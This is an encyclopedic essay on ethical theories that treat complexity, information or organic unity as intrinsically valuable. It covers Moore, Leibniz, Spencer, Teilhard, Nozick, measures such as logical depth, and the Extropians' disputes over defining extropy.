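# Complexity as a source of value: arguments that the growth of patterns or information is intrinsically good

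## What it means to call complexity good, and how complexity is measured

The complexity view is a family of ethical theories that hold that complexity, pattern, novelty or information is good in itself, so a universe with more of it is better, other things being equal. Versions of the idea go back at least to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, around 1700. Evolutionary moralists, computer scientists and transhumanists (who hold that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits) have since proposed their own. Proponents disagree about what complexity is, and critics mostly reply that complexity, however defined, is neither good nor bad in itself.

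Imagine a cave on a lifeless planet where, over a hundred million years, water and minerals have formed lattices as intricate as anything on Earth. Nobody has ever seen the cave or ever will, and nothing will ever live there. An asteroid is about to destroy it, but someone on Earth can deflect the asteroid by pressing a button, without burdening anyone. Some people feel sure that she has a reason to press it, while others cannot see what would be lost if she didn't.

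Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought that nobody would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". G. E. Moore replied in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he did consider it rational. He asked readers to imagine one world with all the mountains, sunsets and stars they most admire, and another that is "simply one heap of filth", and to suppose that no human being could ever see either. Moore held that it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that people would have a duty to produce it if they could produce nothing better. Later in the book he conceded that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty.

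Moore's worlds test the value of beauty, though, and a heap of filth with enough rot and chemistry in it may well be more intricate than a sunset over a mountain. So a reader can side with Moore against Sidgwick and still think that the cave does not matter.

Psychologists have found that many people extend moral concern to things without minds. In one of five studies by Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, 108 people rated sixty things, from a rainforest to rubbish. The more beautiful, sacred, old or rare they found a thing, the more wrong they thought it was to destroy it (the correlation for beauty was 0.69), while its usefulness made no difference. But the researchers did not ask about complexity, and most of the things were ones that people see and live with. Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition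 of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty*, asked about destruction that no human would witness. They told 1,508 people in Singapore about a last surviving human who sets a device to destroy all other life on Earth long after his own death. Respondents' agreement that he acted wrongly was about 5.4 on a scale from one to seven. Of the six attitudes measured, valuing sentient beings for their own sake best predicted the answer, followed closely by valuing non-sentient organisms. Neither attitude concerns lifeless things, such as a cave with nothing living in it. Surveys can also establish only what people value, not whether they are right to value it.

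### Intrinsic and instrumental value

The cave has no visitors because, if tourists would enjoy it or geologists would learn from it, the button would be worth pressing for their sake. Philosophers call this instrumental value, which a thing has because it helps bring about something else that is good. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake. One way to find it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), is to keep asking why something is good. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is perhaps good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. Moore's test was to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would still be good.

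Most praise of complexity fails this test because it treats complexity as a means to health, knowledge or survival. A diverse forest may recover faster from disease and may hold undiscovered drugs, and complex brains solve problems that simple ones cannot. These claims can all be true without supporting the view that complexity is good in itself. Suppose a plain white pill could do everything the forest's undiscovered drugs could do. Anyone who would then see nothing to regret in losing the forest's chemistry valued it only as a means.

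A subtler version of the same mistake is to infer that complexity is good in itself because everything people care about seems to need it. Love and understanding, for instance, may be impossible without an intricate brain. But that would only make complexity a necessary condition of good things. Oxygen has also been necessary for every human joy so far, and nobody values it for its own sake.

Philosophers have also rarely included complexity in their lists of such ends. William Frankena's list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the most comprehensive, includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, and "adventure and novelty", but neither complexity nor information. It includes beauty and harmony only "in objects contemplated", which would exclude the cave.

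In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish value that depends only on a thing's internal properties from value that a thing has for its own sake. The word "intrinsic" is often used for both. If the last surviving copy of a book became more precious, and not just more useful, when the other copies burned, then its extra value depends on its relation to the rest of the world, since its words are the same as theirs were. A theory that complexity is good needs only value for its own sake, so it can allow rarity to add value.

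### Preservation, growth, novelty and information

People often use the name "complexity" for four different claims: that we should preserve the complexity that exists, that its growth is good, that novelty is good, and that information is good. These claims lead to different choices in a library with full shelves. A librarian who wants to preserve complexity keeps the old manuscripts and turns new books away. One who wants complexity to grow destroys a manuscript whenever its space is needed for something more intricate. One who values novelty buys whatever is least like the present stock, even if it is very simple, and has no reason to keep it once it is familiar. One who values information, and measures it in bits, should fill the library with tables of random digits, since no other text holds more bits per page.

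The conflict between preserving complexity and increasing it has the largest practical consequences. Someone who values only preservation can regret every extinction without feeling any duty to fill empty planets, while someone who values only growth has no objection to replacing whatever exists, including people, with something more complex.

The thesis that human values are themselves complex is about how much it would take to write down what people want, and it differs from all four.

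### Three measures

The librarian with the random digits has followed a definition of complexity to its logical conclusion, so complexity needs to be defined carefully. Three definitions are common.

Shannon entropy is the average unpredictability of a source of messages. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 for engineers who wanted to know how much a channel can carry. If a source emits symbols with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its entropy per symbol is

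$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has zero. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2012) stress in *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth* that entropy does not measure meaning or reference. Shannon warned that he was using the word "information" in a special technical sense.

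Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string of symbols, with no need for a source or for probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A different computer changes the result by at most a constant, because any universal computer can simulate any other. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s.

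Logical depth is the running time, rather than the length, of the shortest (or nearly shortest) program that outputs the string. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed it and explains the reasoning in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). By Occam's razor, the shortest program is the most plausible account of how the string came about, so its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history. A deep object is therefore one with internal evidence of a long history.

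The words "or nearly shortest" are needed because a program one bit longer than the shortest might run a thousand times faster, and it would be odd to call a string deep over a one-bit difference. So Bennett's exact definition has two parameters. An object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that outputs it in less than time $d$ could be shortened by at least $s$ bits. The value of $s$ measures how implausible a quick origin is. If $s$ is 100, a quick origin would require a coincidence about as unlikely as a hundred heads in a row.

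Bennett gives two examples in *Complexity in the Universe*. The powder left when a hammer smashes a pane of glass is shallow because the blow took only an instant, even though the powder is full of matching surfaces, like an enormous jigsaw puzzle. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution plausibly accounts for it.

### Three strings of a million bits

Take a million zeros, the record of a million tosses of a fair coin, and the first million binary digits of pi.

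A loop that prints "0" a million times outputs the first string. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits and the rest of the loop takes little more, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The program finishes about as fast as a computer can print, so the string is shallow.

For the coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a million can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The shortest program is therefore, in effect, "print the following" and then the whole string, which makes the Kolmogorov complexity about a million bits, by far the highest of the three. But that program also runs fast, so the string is as shallow as the zeros.

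The digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, and ordinary compression software could not shorten them. Yet a short program can compute them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. That program has to do a lot of arithmetic before it can print them.

| String | Shannon entropy of the source | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | 0 bits | Tiny | Minimal |
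| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Minimal |
| A million binary digits of pi | 0 bits, for a source that always emits pi | Small | Probably higher than the other two |

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye base an ethics on logical depth and state that the first million digits of pi are deep. Bennett wrote more cautiously that the second million have "the possibility of being deep", which remained unproven because a short, fast program for computing them might exist that nobody has found. Good modern methods compute a million binary digits of pi in about a second on an ordinary computer, so the digits are not very deep, if they are deep at all.

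The middle row is a problem for anyone who equates information with value, because the coin tosses score highest on both measures that count bits. By that standard, overwriting every library and hard drive on Earth with noise would be an improvement. Bennett points out that a genome contains less information than a random sequence of the same length, because it has to encode something that works, and that the information it does contain reflects its leftover randomness rather than its organization. Scrambling the genome would therefore raise the count. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, compares the DNA of a California condor to a hot gas, since both take a great many bits to describe.

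Logical depth avoids this result, and Szabo thought that it "comes closer to measuring value". Random strings are shallow by definition, so Deacon and Koutroufinis are wrong about depth when they accuse it and the other algorithmic measures of ranking disorder highest. But they are right that depth, like Shannon's formula, doesn't account for meaning, and a deep string might encode a symphony or a plan for a massacre.

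### The neutrality objection

The most general objection to complexity views is the neutrality objection, which holds that complexity is neither good nor bad in itself, since equally complex things can be good, bad or indifferent. No choice of measure removes it. Bennett (2013) tried out depth as a measure of good in his lecture slides *Computation and Civilization*, but raised this objection himself: "A nuclear weapon is complex, but not good." A parasite that blinds children has an intricate life cycle. A snowflake is intricate too, but it is hard to care much whether one more forms.

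A defender can answer this form of the objection by granting that the bomb is bad overall and maintaining that its complexity is a small good, outweighed by its effects. Hedonists say something similar about a sadist's pleasure. Bennett suggested an answer along these lines. He proposed averaging over the consequences, and noted that Hiroshima lost a great deal of complexity in a few seconds, much of it in private thoughts and relationships that nobody could reconstruct from the rubble. But his answer awkwardly implies that the bombing was wrong because of the patterns it destroyed, whereas most people would object first to the burning and killing of people, whom they would not think of as patterns.

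The objection is harder to answer when everything except complexity stays fixed. Take two diseases that cause exactly the same suffering and the same deaths, one through a simple poison and the other through an elaborate cascade of molecular signals. On a complexity view, the world with the second disease is, to that extent, better. Or take two equally miserable lives, one monotonous and the other full of varied torments. If the second is no better, or is worse, then complexity is not adding value in the way the theory requires. A defender can accept that the more complex disease and the more varied misery are better, or can restrict the theory to certain kinds of complexity. The second response is more popular, but if the chosen kind turns out to be complexity that makes lives go well, then welfare is the source of the value and complexity is only a means to it.

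### Four questions for any complexity view

A proposal that complexity is good has no definite content until it answers four questions.

1. *Which measure?* The three strings already come out in different orders, and there are other candidates. Effective complexity, a measure that Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd devised, counts only the length of an object's regularities and ignores its random part. It puts pi down near the zeros, because one short rule covers all of pi's regularity. Physical things raise a further problem, since somebody has to decide how to turn them into strings and how finely. Even the cave is in doubt. Bennett notes that an old rock can carry evidence of its great age and still not be deep, if a computer could run through the ageing quickly. A hundred million years of dripping water may amount to very little computation.

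2. *Must anyone experience the complexity?* If the answer is no, the cave has a claim on the person at the button. If it is yes, the theory is about rich experience, which is much easier to believe and much closer to what Sidgwick thought all along.

3. *Do copies count?* On Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth alike, a second copy adds almost nothing. Bennett uses a flask of sterile broth as his example. One bacterium makes a vast difference to the organized complexity in it, and the millions of descendants that follow make hardly any. That seems right for books, where the loss of the last copy is the disaster. It is alarming for people. Bennett saw the difficulty and answered that people's experiences scarcely overlap, so that no person is a copy of another. His answer rests on a fact about how people happen to differ, and it gives no protection to two beings who really were alike.

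4. *How does complexity weigh against welfare?* The button was free, and real choices seldom are. A firefighter who can carry out either a child or the only manuscript of a great lost play needs to know the rate of exchange. Moore kept the rate very low: as things stand, he thought, people must always put off the pursuit of mere beauty for the sake of some greater good. A complexity view with a rate like that only breaks ties, and almost nobody would need to act differently for having accepted it. With a higher rate it starts to have practical consequences, and there will be some manuscript, or some large enough collection of them, for which the firefighter ought to leave the child.

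## Variety, evolution and organic unity as goods, from Leibniz to Nozick

Leibniz denied that welfare always takes priority over variety, though he never said how much of one is worth how much of the other. In the *Theodicy* (1710) he wrote that God values a man above a lion, but that nobody can be sure God would prefer one man to the whole lion species. He held that the happiness of rational creatures is one of God's aims, but not the only or final one. His account of God's other aims in creating the world is an early and unusually exact version of the view that complexity is good in itself.

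### Simple laws and rich phenomena

In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz observed that if someone scatters points over a sheet of paper at random, some formula will always generate a line through all of them in the order they were drawn. Every possible world therefore obeys some law, so lawfulness alone doesn't make one world better than another. Worlds differ in how complicated their laws have to be, and anything that follows an extremely complicated law "passes for random". Leibniz thought God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena", like a curve that is easy to construct and has remarkable properties. Chaitin has traced the basic idea of Kolmogorov complexity to this passage.

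Lane (2010), in *Leibniz's Best World Claim Restructured*, restates Leibniz's criterion in modern terms. The simplest hypotheses are the laws and starting conditions with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. For richness, he borrows the physicists Julian Barbour and Lee Smolin's measure of variety, which is roughly how different the parts of a system are from one another. In an old town with crooked lanes, a visitor can work out where she is from a map of a few houses. She would need to see many more in a town built on a grid, so the grid has less variety. A heap of dead computers might still have more variety than a patch of forest, so Lane proposes measuring variety across a collection of snapshots taken over time, since the forest keeps changing and the heap doesn't.

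Neither half of the criterion is enough by itself. A million zeros follow a very short rule but have no variety. A million coin tosses have plenty, if variety means how little of a position's surroundings one needs to see to identify it, because a stretch of forty tosses singles out almost any position in the string. But no rule much shorter than the string itself generates them. The digits of pi do well on both counts, so Leibniz could rank pi above noise without mentioning running time, which logical depth relies on.

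Leibniz's criterion and logical depth can still give different rankings. The string made by writing the counting numbers in order, 123456789101112 and so on, follows a very simple rule and contains every finite sequence of digits, including every book ever written, translated into digits by any code. It therefore ranks high on Leibniz's criterion. But a computer can print it almost as fast as it can print zeros, so it is logically shallow. Depth seems to give the better answer, since it is hard to believe that a list of numbers is among the finest things a universe could contain.

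It is also unclear how to combine simplicity with richness. Lane uses the physicist Max Tegmark's conjecture that adding laws to a world makes it richer up to a point, after which the laws interfere with each other and the richness falls. If that's right, God can ignore every world past the peak, because some simpler world is just as rich. Before the peak, each gain in richness makes the world less simple, and Leibniz didn't say how much simplicity a given gain in richness is worth. His criterion therefore rules out many worlds but doesn't choose among the rest.

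A worse problem is that "create everything possible" is a very short instruction with the richest possible result, which would include every possible plague. Leibniz replied that such a creation would destroy the beauty of the universe and leave God nothing to choose, and he argued that not all possible things fit together in one space. But Lane points out that Leibniz also recognised there could be separate worlds unrelated to this one, and those would not need to fit together.

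Lane finds two reasons in Leibniz why God would care about variety, only the second of which is a complexity view. Sometimes Leibniz argued that a varied world under simple laws gives the greatest pleasure to the minds that study it, which makes variety good for the sake of minds. More often he treated existence as good in itself, and imagined all possible things competing to exist, with the combination that contains the most reality winning.

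Neither answer fully persuades Lane, who doubts that someone with a chronic illness will take much joy in the subtlety of her pathogen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, Leibniz held that evil can exist only as a local imperfection in some larger good. Simple laws might fit into that defence, since a law of nature with an exception for every child who catches smallpox would be less simple. But the defence works only if simpler laws are worth more than sparing those children. Leibniz could infer that the larger good justified the evil because a perfect God had chosen to allow it. His secular successors kept his admiration for variety but cannot make that inference.

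### From "more evolved" to "better"

Herbert Spencer, the most widely read English philosopher of the late nineteenth century, attributed to evolution the variety and order that Leibniz had attributed to God's choice. He defined evolution as a change from "indefinite, incoherent homogeneity" to "definite, coherent heterogeneity", roughly from the uniform and loose to the varied and tightly organised. For example, a fertilised egg becomes an animal with organs, and a band of hunters a society with trades.

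Spencer applied the same idea to conduct in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), which became the opening part of *The Principles of Ethics*. A microscopic animal swims at random until it bumps into food or is eaten, while a civilised adult coordinates thousands of acts towards distant ends, including the survival of her children and the good of her neighbours. Spencer concluded that the conduct people call "good" is the relatively more evolved conduct.

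Moore answered in *Principia Ethica* that being more evolved is "a very different thing" from being higher or better, and that Spencer had not tried to show that they go together. Darwin's theory doesn't connect them either. The "fittest" who survive are those fittest to survive, and evolution often makes organisms simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut, though their ancestors had one. Moore wrote "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us" as a dry comment on Victorians who took their own survival as proof that they were a higher race than Native Americans.

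Moore also noticed that Spencer might not have held the view. Elsewhere in the same book Spencer wrote that the good is the pleasurable. On that reading, degree of evolution is only a sign of where to find pleasure, and complexity has instrumental value at most. Spencer would then have to prove that more evolved conduct is always, on the whole, more pleasant, which Moore thought would be extremely difficult.

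Moore had a more general argument, now called the open-question argument, against equating goodness with evolution, pleasure or some other property. He held that whatever definition of "good" someone offers, one can always ask "with significance" whether the thing so defined is itself good. If "good" simply meant "complex", asking whether a complex thing is good would be asking whether a complex thing is complex, and nobody who understood the words could wonder about the answer. But people do wonder whether complex things are good. Someone can agree that the tax code is exceedingly complex, for example, and still ask whether it is good in any way. So "good" does not mean "complex". Moore called the mistake of defining good in this way the naturalistic fallacy.

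Moore's open question argument refutes less than it seems to. Later philosophers pointed out that "Is water H₂O?" was an open question in 1700, although water was H₂O all along. Two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property, so the argument cannot rule out that goodness is some kind of complexity. It also doesn't refute the more modest claim that complex things are in fact good, just as a hedonist can hold that pleasure is good without defining good as pleasure. Moore accepted that all good things might share some further property, but he insisted that someone would have to show that they do.

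The argument does count against anyone who measures an increase in complexity and concludes, without a further premise, that things have improved. Chemists had experimental evidence that water is H₂O. A defender of complexity needs comparable grounds for thinking that complexity is good, and Moore's own proposal was to imagine things in isolation and judge their value.

### Moore changes his mind

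His unseen worlds, the beautiful one and the heap of filth, were an experiment of this kind. He aimed it at Sidgwick, who had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that nothing outside human beings seems good on reflection unless it is related in some way to consciousness or feeling. Sidgwick thought people should protect beautiful scenery, but for the sake of those who might enjoy it.

Moore's experiment is harder to carry out than he made it sound. Anyone who pictures the beautiful world pictures how it would look to someone, and probably enjoys the picture a little. Imagining the heap of filth also brings its smell to mind. People who prefer the beautiful world may therefore only be expressing a preference about what to look at, which is consistent with Sidgwick's view that beauty has no value apart from someone's contemplation of it.

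Moore eventually gave up far more than he had conceded in *Principia*. In *Ethics* (1912), which he came to prefer to *Principia*, he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. That would exclude the beautiful world and every lifeless pattern, however intricate. So nine years after publishing the best-known argument that unobserved things can be good, Moore no longer accepted it. His change of mind doesn't prove that he was wrong the first time, but complexity theorists who cite the two worlds ought to mention it.

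### Evolution with minds in it

One way around the dispute is to hold that nothing is wholly without experience. Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician and philosopher, thought that even the simplest events in nature have some faint feeling. In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933) he wrote that the universe is directed to the production of beauty, by which he meant a harmony of contrasting elements within an experience. He thought that more contrast, if harmonized, makes an experience more intense and better. This is a kind of complexity view, but Moore's beautiful world can't be used to test it, because Whitehead's metaphysics rules out worlds without experience.

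Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, reached a similar position from the fossil record. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* around 1940, but the Church refused him permission to publish it, and it appeared only in 1955, after his death. Its central claim is the law of complexity and consciousness, which holds that the more complex and better organized a material structure is, the more developed its consciousness. Complexity here depends on the number of parts and on how closely they are linked, so neither a heap of sand nor a crystal, which repeats the same pattern, counts as complex. Teilhard saw a trend towards both complexity and consciousness in the growth of animal nervous systems. He expected it to continue in the "noosphere", the layer of human thought that spreads over the planet through communication, and to end in a final union of minds that he called the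 Omega Point and identified with Christ.

The law has trouble even as a claim about brains. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain, yet people born without one are conscious. A defender can answer that the cerebellum lacks the right kind of linkage, but then consciousness depends on that kind of linkage rather than on complexity in general. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the book in 1961, dismissed most of it as nonsense.

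Even if Teilhard's law of complexity-consciousness were true, it would not make complexity valuable for its own sake. Teilhard cared about consciousness and its union with God, and he saw complexity as their outward side. A reader who shares his values but doubts his law therefore has no reason to want a more complex universe.

Teilhard partly influenced transhumanism. In a 1949 essay on democracy he wrote of every person's chance of "trans-humanizing" himself. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the name Omega Point for a final state of the universe in which unlimited computation brings the dead back to life. Eric Steinhart's *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008) also traces Teilhard's influence to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose account of cosmic evolution is similar. They kept the idea that evolution moves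 upward but mostly left out Christ.

Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, admired Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his book, but his own evolutionary humanism had no God. Huxley's grandfather, Thomas Henry Huxley, had argued in a famous Oxford lecture in 1893 that acting ethically means fighting the process of evolution rather than imitating it. Fifty years later, Julian argued nearly the opposite in the same lecture series. He said that human beings are now the agents of evolution on Earth, and that it is right for them "to realize ever new possibilities in evolution".

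Huxley added that this applied especially to possibilities that people value for their own sake. His argument depends largely on this qualification, because new nerve agents are also new possibilities, and he could exclude them only because he already knew which possibilities were worth having. In 1944 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made the related objection that facts about the direction of evolution can help people bring about good things but cannot establish which things are good. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), Huxley measured progress by control over the environment and independence from it, not by complexity.

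Transhumanism got its name from Huxley, who used the word in a 1951 lecture and as the title of a 1957 essay. In the essay he explained it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He had in mind better social conditions, fuller use of human abilities and limits on population. He was also a committed eugenicist, and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Other people brought the ideas of thinking machines and uploaded minds to the movement, and neither appears in the essay.

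### Nozick's organic unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick tried to show that valuable things share a property and that this property accounts for their value, something Moore had accused Spencer of never attempting. Nozick called the property organic unity, the degree to which diverse parts are bound into one whole.

Wang (2007), in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity*, sets out how Nozick thought the property works. With the tightness of the unity held fixed, a thing has more organic unity the more diverse its parts are. With the diversity held fixed, it has more organic unity the more tightly its parts are bound. If $U$ is unity and $D$ is diversity, then

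$$\text{intrinsic value} = f(U, D),$$

where $f$ rises with each of them. The two pull against each other, because diverse material is harder to unify. A heap has diversity without unity, and a block of pure iron has unity with hardly any diversity. Nozick added that an organic unity does something to keep itself going, whereas a heap "just lies there like a lump". Moore had used the same phrase for something else, namely a whole whose value differs from the combined value of its parts, such as the awareness of a beautiful thing.

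John Danaher's *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs Nozick's case for the theory as an inference to the best explanation. People rank things in many fields, and each ranking seems to follow organic unity. Critics praise paintings that bring varied forms and colours together. Scientists prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it unifies more phenomena. Most people rank humans above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks. Nozick thought that biologists would arrive at the same order if they ranked these things by how intricately each regulates itself.

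He also set conditions that any basic measure of value should meet, such as putting things in some order and explaining why it is good to care about good things. Organic unity meets the latter condition, he argued, because to prize or care for a thing is to unite oneself with it. He hoped this would also answer someone who asks why he shouldn't steal if he can get away with it. On his view, stealing makes the thief's own life less valuable, even if the thief never feels the loss.

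Nozick would have been "more than happy" if organic unity accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in intrinsic value, and he thought that even 60 per cent would be a good start. He also didn't expect to be able to compare things across fields in most cases. That caution protects the theory from some absurd results, such as ranking a large corporation above each of its employees, but it also means the theory can't help a firefighter choose between saving a child and saving a manuscript.

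The evidence for the rankings is thin. Danaher found that Nozick cites supporting works in his notes without surveying any field or discussing contrary views. The ranking of organisms could also be explained by people caring about creatures in proportion to how much they think and feel, which would give the same order, from humans down to rocks. To separate the two explanations, Nozick would need examples of things that are highly organized but feel nothing, and people's reactions to those are much less clear.

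Organic unity also depends on which relations one considers. Nozick compared a musical performance with a gramophone record of it. The two have the same abstract structure, yet he denied that the record has much organic unity as a physical object, because the relations that unify the notes as music do not especially unify the grooves in a disc. The two would have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program could convert one into the other. Nozick's answer fits better with how people value music and records, but it means that nobody can determine a thing's value from a complete description of its structure without first judging which relations count.

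Evil things can be highly unified. A concentration camp combines trains, guards, ledgers and work schedules into one efficient system. Nozick replied that such a camp has an organized unity but its purpose is to destroy organic unities, and he treated disvalue as a force opposed to value, not merely as its absence. Wang reports that Nozick considered either giving the camp a high degree of value with a negative sign or marking it down for its lack of goodness. Wang thinks Nozick leaned towards the latter.

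Neither way works for the two equally harmful diseases, one simple and the other elaborate. Diseases have no purpose, so an appeal to purpose does not apply. If only their effects count against them, the elaborate disease comes out better, because both destroy the same amount of organic unity and its own structure is more intricate. If the organic unity of anything destructive counts as negative value, the elaborate disease comes out worse. Most people would call the two equally bad, and Nozick could agree only by ignoring the diseases' own organic unity, the property that is meant to account for nearly all value.

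Simon Hailwood, whose *Exploring Nozick* (1996) is one of the few detailed discussions of the theory, complained that Nozick never explained how unity and diversity combine (the $f$ in the formula). A monastery is tightly unified and fairly uniform, while a port city is diverse and loosely held together, and the theory cannot rank them without some way to weigh unity against diversity. Hailwood also worried about bad art and oppressive societies, which achieve a kind of unity by ignoring differences. Nozick's insistence that the unity must work through the differences between the parts is only the beginning of an answer.

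Reviewers were divided. One, in *Think Tank* (1982), found "not wholly comprehensible abstractions" in the section on ethics. Another, in Boston Review's *Philosophical Explanations*, was far from persuaded that all value is organic unity but was impressed by how hard it is to produce a serious objection. Some of that difficulty surely comes from the theory's vagueness, because counterexamples are hard to find when nobody can say how much organic unity an example has.

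In *Value Theory* (2006), Thomas Hurka objects to the search for a single fundamental value. He grants that a theory should unify values where it can, but not by overriding goods that seem compelling in their own right, and he doubts that all goods reduce to one. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he counted organic unity, the bringing together of many contrasting activities, as part of the good life. He treated it as one good among several and as a feature of people's lives.

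Wang tried to rescue the theory by giving it a utilitarian foundation. On one of his two versions, people should pursue organic unity to the extent that doing so satisfies their considered preferences, and how far it does is an empirical question. That would explain why nobody should admire the camps. But as Wang acknowledges, it also makes the pursuit of organic unity purely instrumental. This gives up the claim that made the theory interesting, which is that organic unity is intrinsically valuable. Others have wanted to keep that claim. *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy*, for example, bases the intrinsic value of ecosystems and species on it.

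Danaher's most troubling objection is that if organic unity puts humans above worms, it should also put some humans above others, since people differ in how much they can take in and unify. Someone with advanced dementia, whose memories and plans no longer fit together, would have less intrinsic value than she had ten years earlier. Danaher finds the idea that some human lives are worth less than others abhorrent, and he admits that he doesn't know what to do about it. Nozick could reply that the differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and worms, but even a small inequality would contradict the belief that everyone counts the same.

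## The Extropians and complexity as a "fundamental good", 1988–1999

Julian Huxley's hope that people would carry evolution further became the programme of an organized movement in California in the late 1980s. In 1988 Max More, a British graduate student in philosophy, and Tom Morrow (the pen name of Tom Bell, later a law professor) launched the magazine *Extropy*. Morrow had coined the word as an opposite of "entropy", and the magazine's followers called themselves Extropians. Ben Goertzel, who later proposed his own growth principle, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

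Much of the argument took place on an email list run by More's Extropy Institute. According to the website doc.surf, its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the programmer Hal Finney; Nick Szabo, whose notes on measuring complexity date from 1994; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later known for his warnings about AI. Extropians wanted much longer lives, greater intelligence and settlements in space, and most wanted far less government. The *Ottawa Citizen* (1995) listed Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, complexity theory and comic books among their influences. Jim McClellan's *Observer* cover story *The Tomorrow People* (1995) portrayed them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

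In *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's creed, More (1996) gave an account of evolution similar to Spencer's, in which nature began as mindless matter and rose through instinct to conscious thought. Extropians sought to "sustain and quicken this evolutionary process of expanding extropy". Whether this means they valued complexity for its own sake depends on what extropy is, which they argued about for years.

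### A quantity, a process or a metaphor

In the January 1996 version of the *Principles*, More defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". When he posted the text to the list in July, a subscriber named Lyle Burkhead (1996) replied, "Measure? in what units?" He also asked why anyone should want more of all eight things, whatever form they took. He could understand wanting more intelligence, but he questioned wanting more experience "no matter what kind of experience it is".

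More replied the next day that he wasn't attached to the word "measure", and suggested "extent". An earlier definition had called extropy a process of increasing these things, until someone objected to that too. He had also dropped "energy", because "vitality" covered it, and "experience", because it was too vague. He had meant experience of extropic kinds, but saying so "would make the definition partly circular". He seems not to have noticed that this concession also affects the other terms. Some information and some growth aren't worth having either, and if "extropy" covers only the worthwhile kinds, the whole definition relies on a standard of worth that it doesn't state.

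Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student of computational neuroscience, preferred the older definition. Sandberg (1996) objected to treating intelligence as a golden liquid in the brain rather than an ability to act, and he thought that static extropy would not be extropy. He was sure that extropy was somehow linked to complexity, but he thought it too early to put numbers on extropy because complexity theorists were still struggling to define complexity. The same day, another subscriber, Eric Watt Forste (1996), asked the list's mathematicians for a measure of complexity that would not count randomness. Bennett had published one, logical depth, in 1988.

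In December, Romana Machado (1996) asked in *Can we develop a better definition of extropy?* what kind of system extropy, supposedly a measure, applied to. She could see how to measure energy, information and diversity, but not life, opportunity or experience. She also noted that the information in a signal, in Shannon's sense, is the signal's entropy, so the definition of extropy included entropy even though the word was coined to mean its opposite. Max More replied that "extropy" had never been a technical term but was a metaphor for "the kinds of things we value", and that physicists already had the word "negentropy" for negative entropy.

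He went on revising the definition for years.

| Date | Extropy is | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | A measure | Intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth |
| December 1996 | An extent, in a person or culture | Intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, personal growth |
| 1998 | An extent, in a system | Intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement |
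| March 1999 (draft) | A metaphor | The values and attitudes of people who want to overcome human limits |
| 2003 | An extent, in a living or organizational system | Intelligence, functional order, vitality, capacity and drive for improvement |

Diversity, the ingredient closest to what Leibniz admired, disappeared in 1998.

### Why lowering entropy is not enough

Some subscribers still hoped to define extropy in physical terms. In August 1997 José Gomes Filho, a professor, proposed treating extropy $X$ as the complement of entropy and suggested that life appears only where extropy is rising ($dX/dt > 0$). Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Extropy and Life*, pointed out that freezing a liquid also lowers its entropy. Eighteen grams of water lose about 22 joules per kelvin when they freeze (the surroundings gain more than that, as the second law of thermodynamics requires), but freezing does not make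 the water alive. He suspected that "extropy", like "complexity", would turn out on close study to be several simpler concepts.

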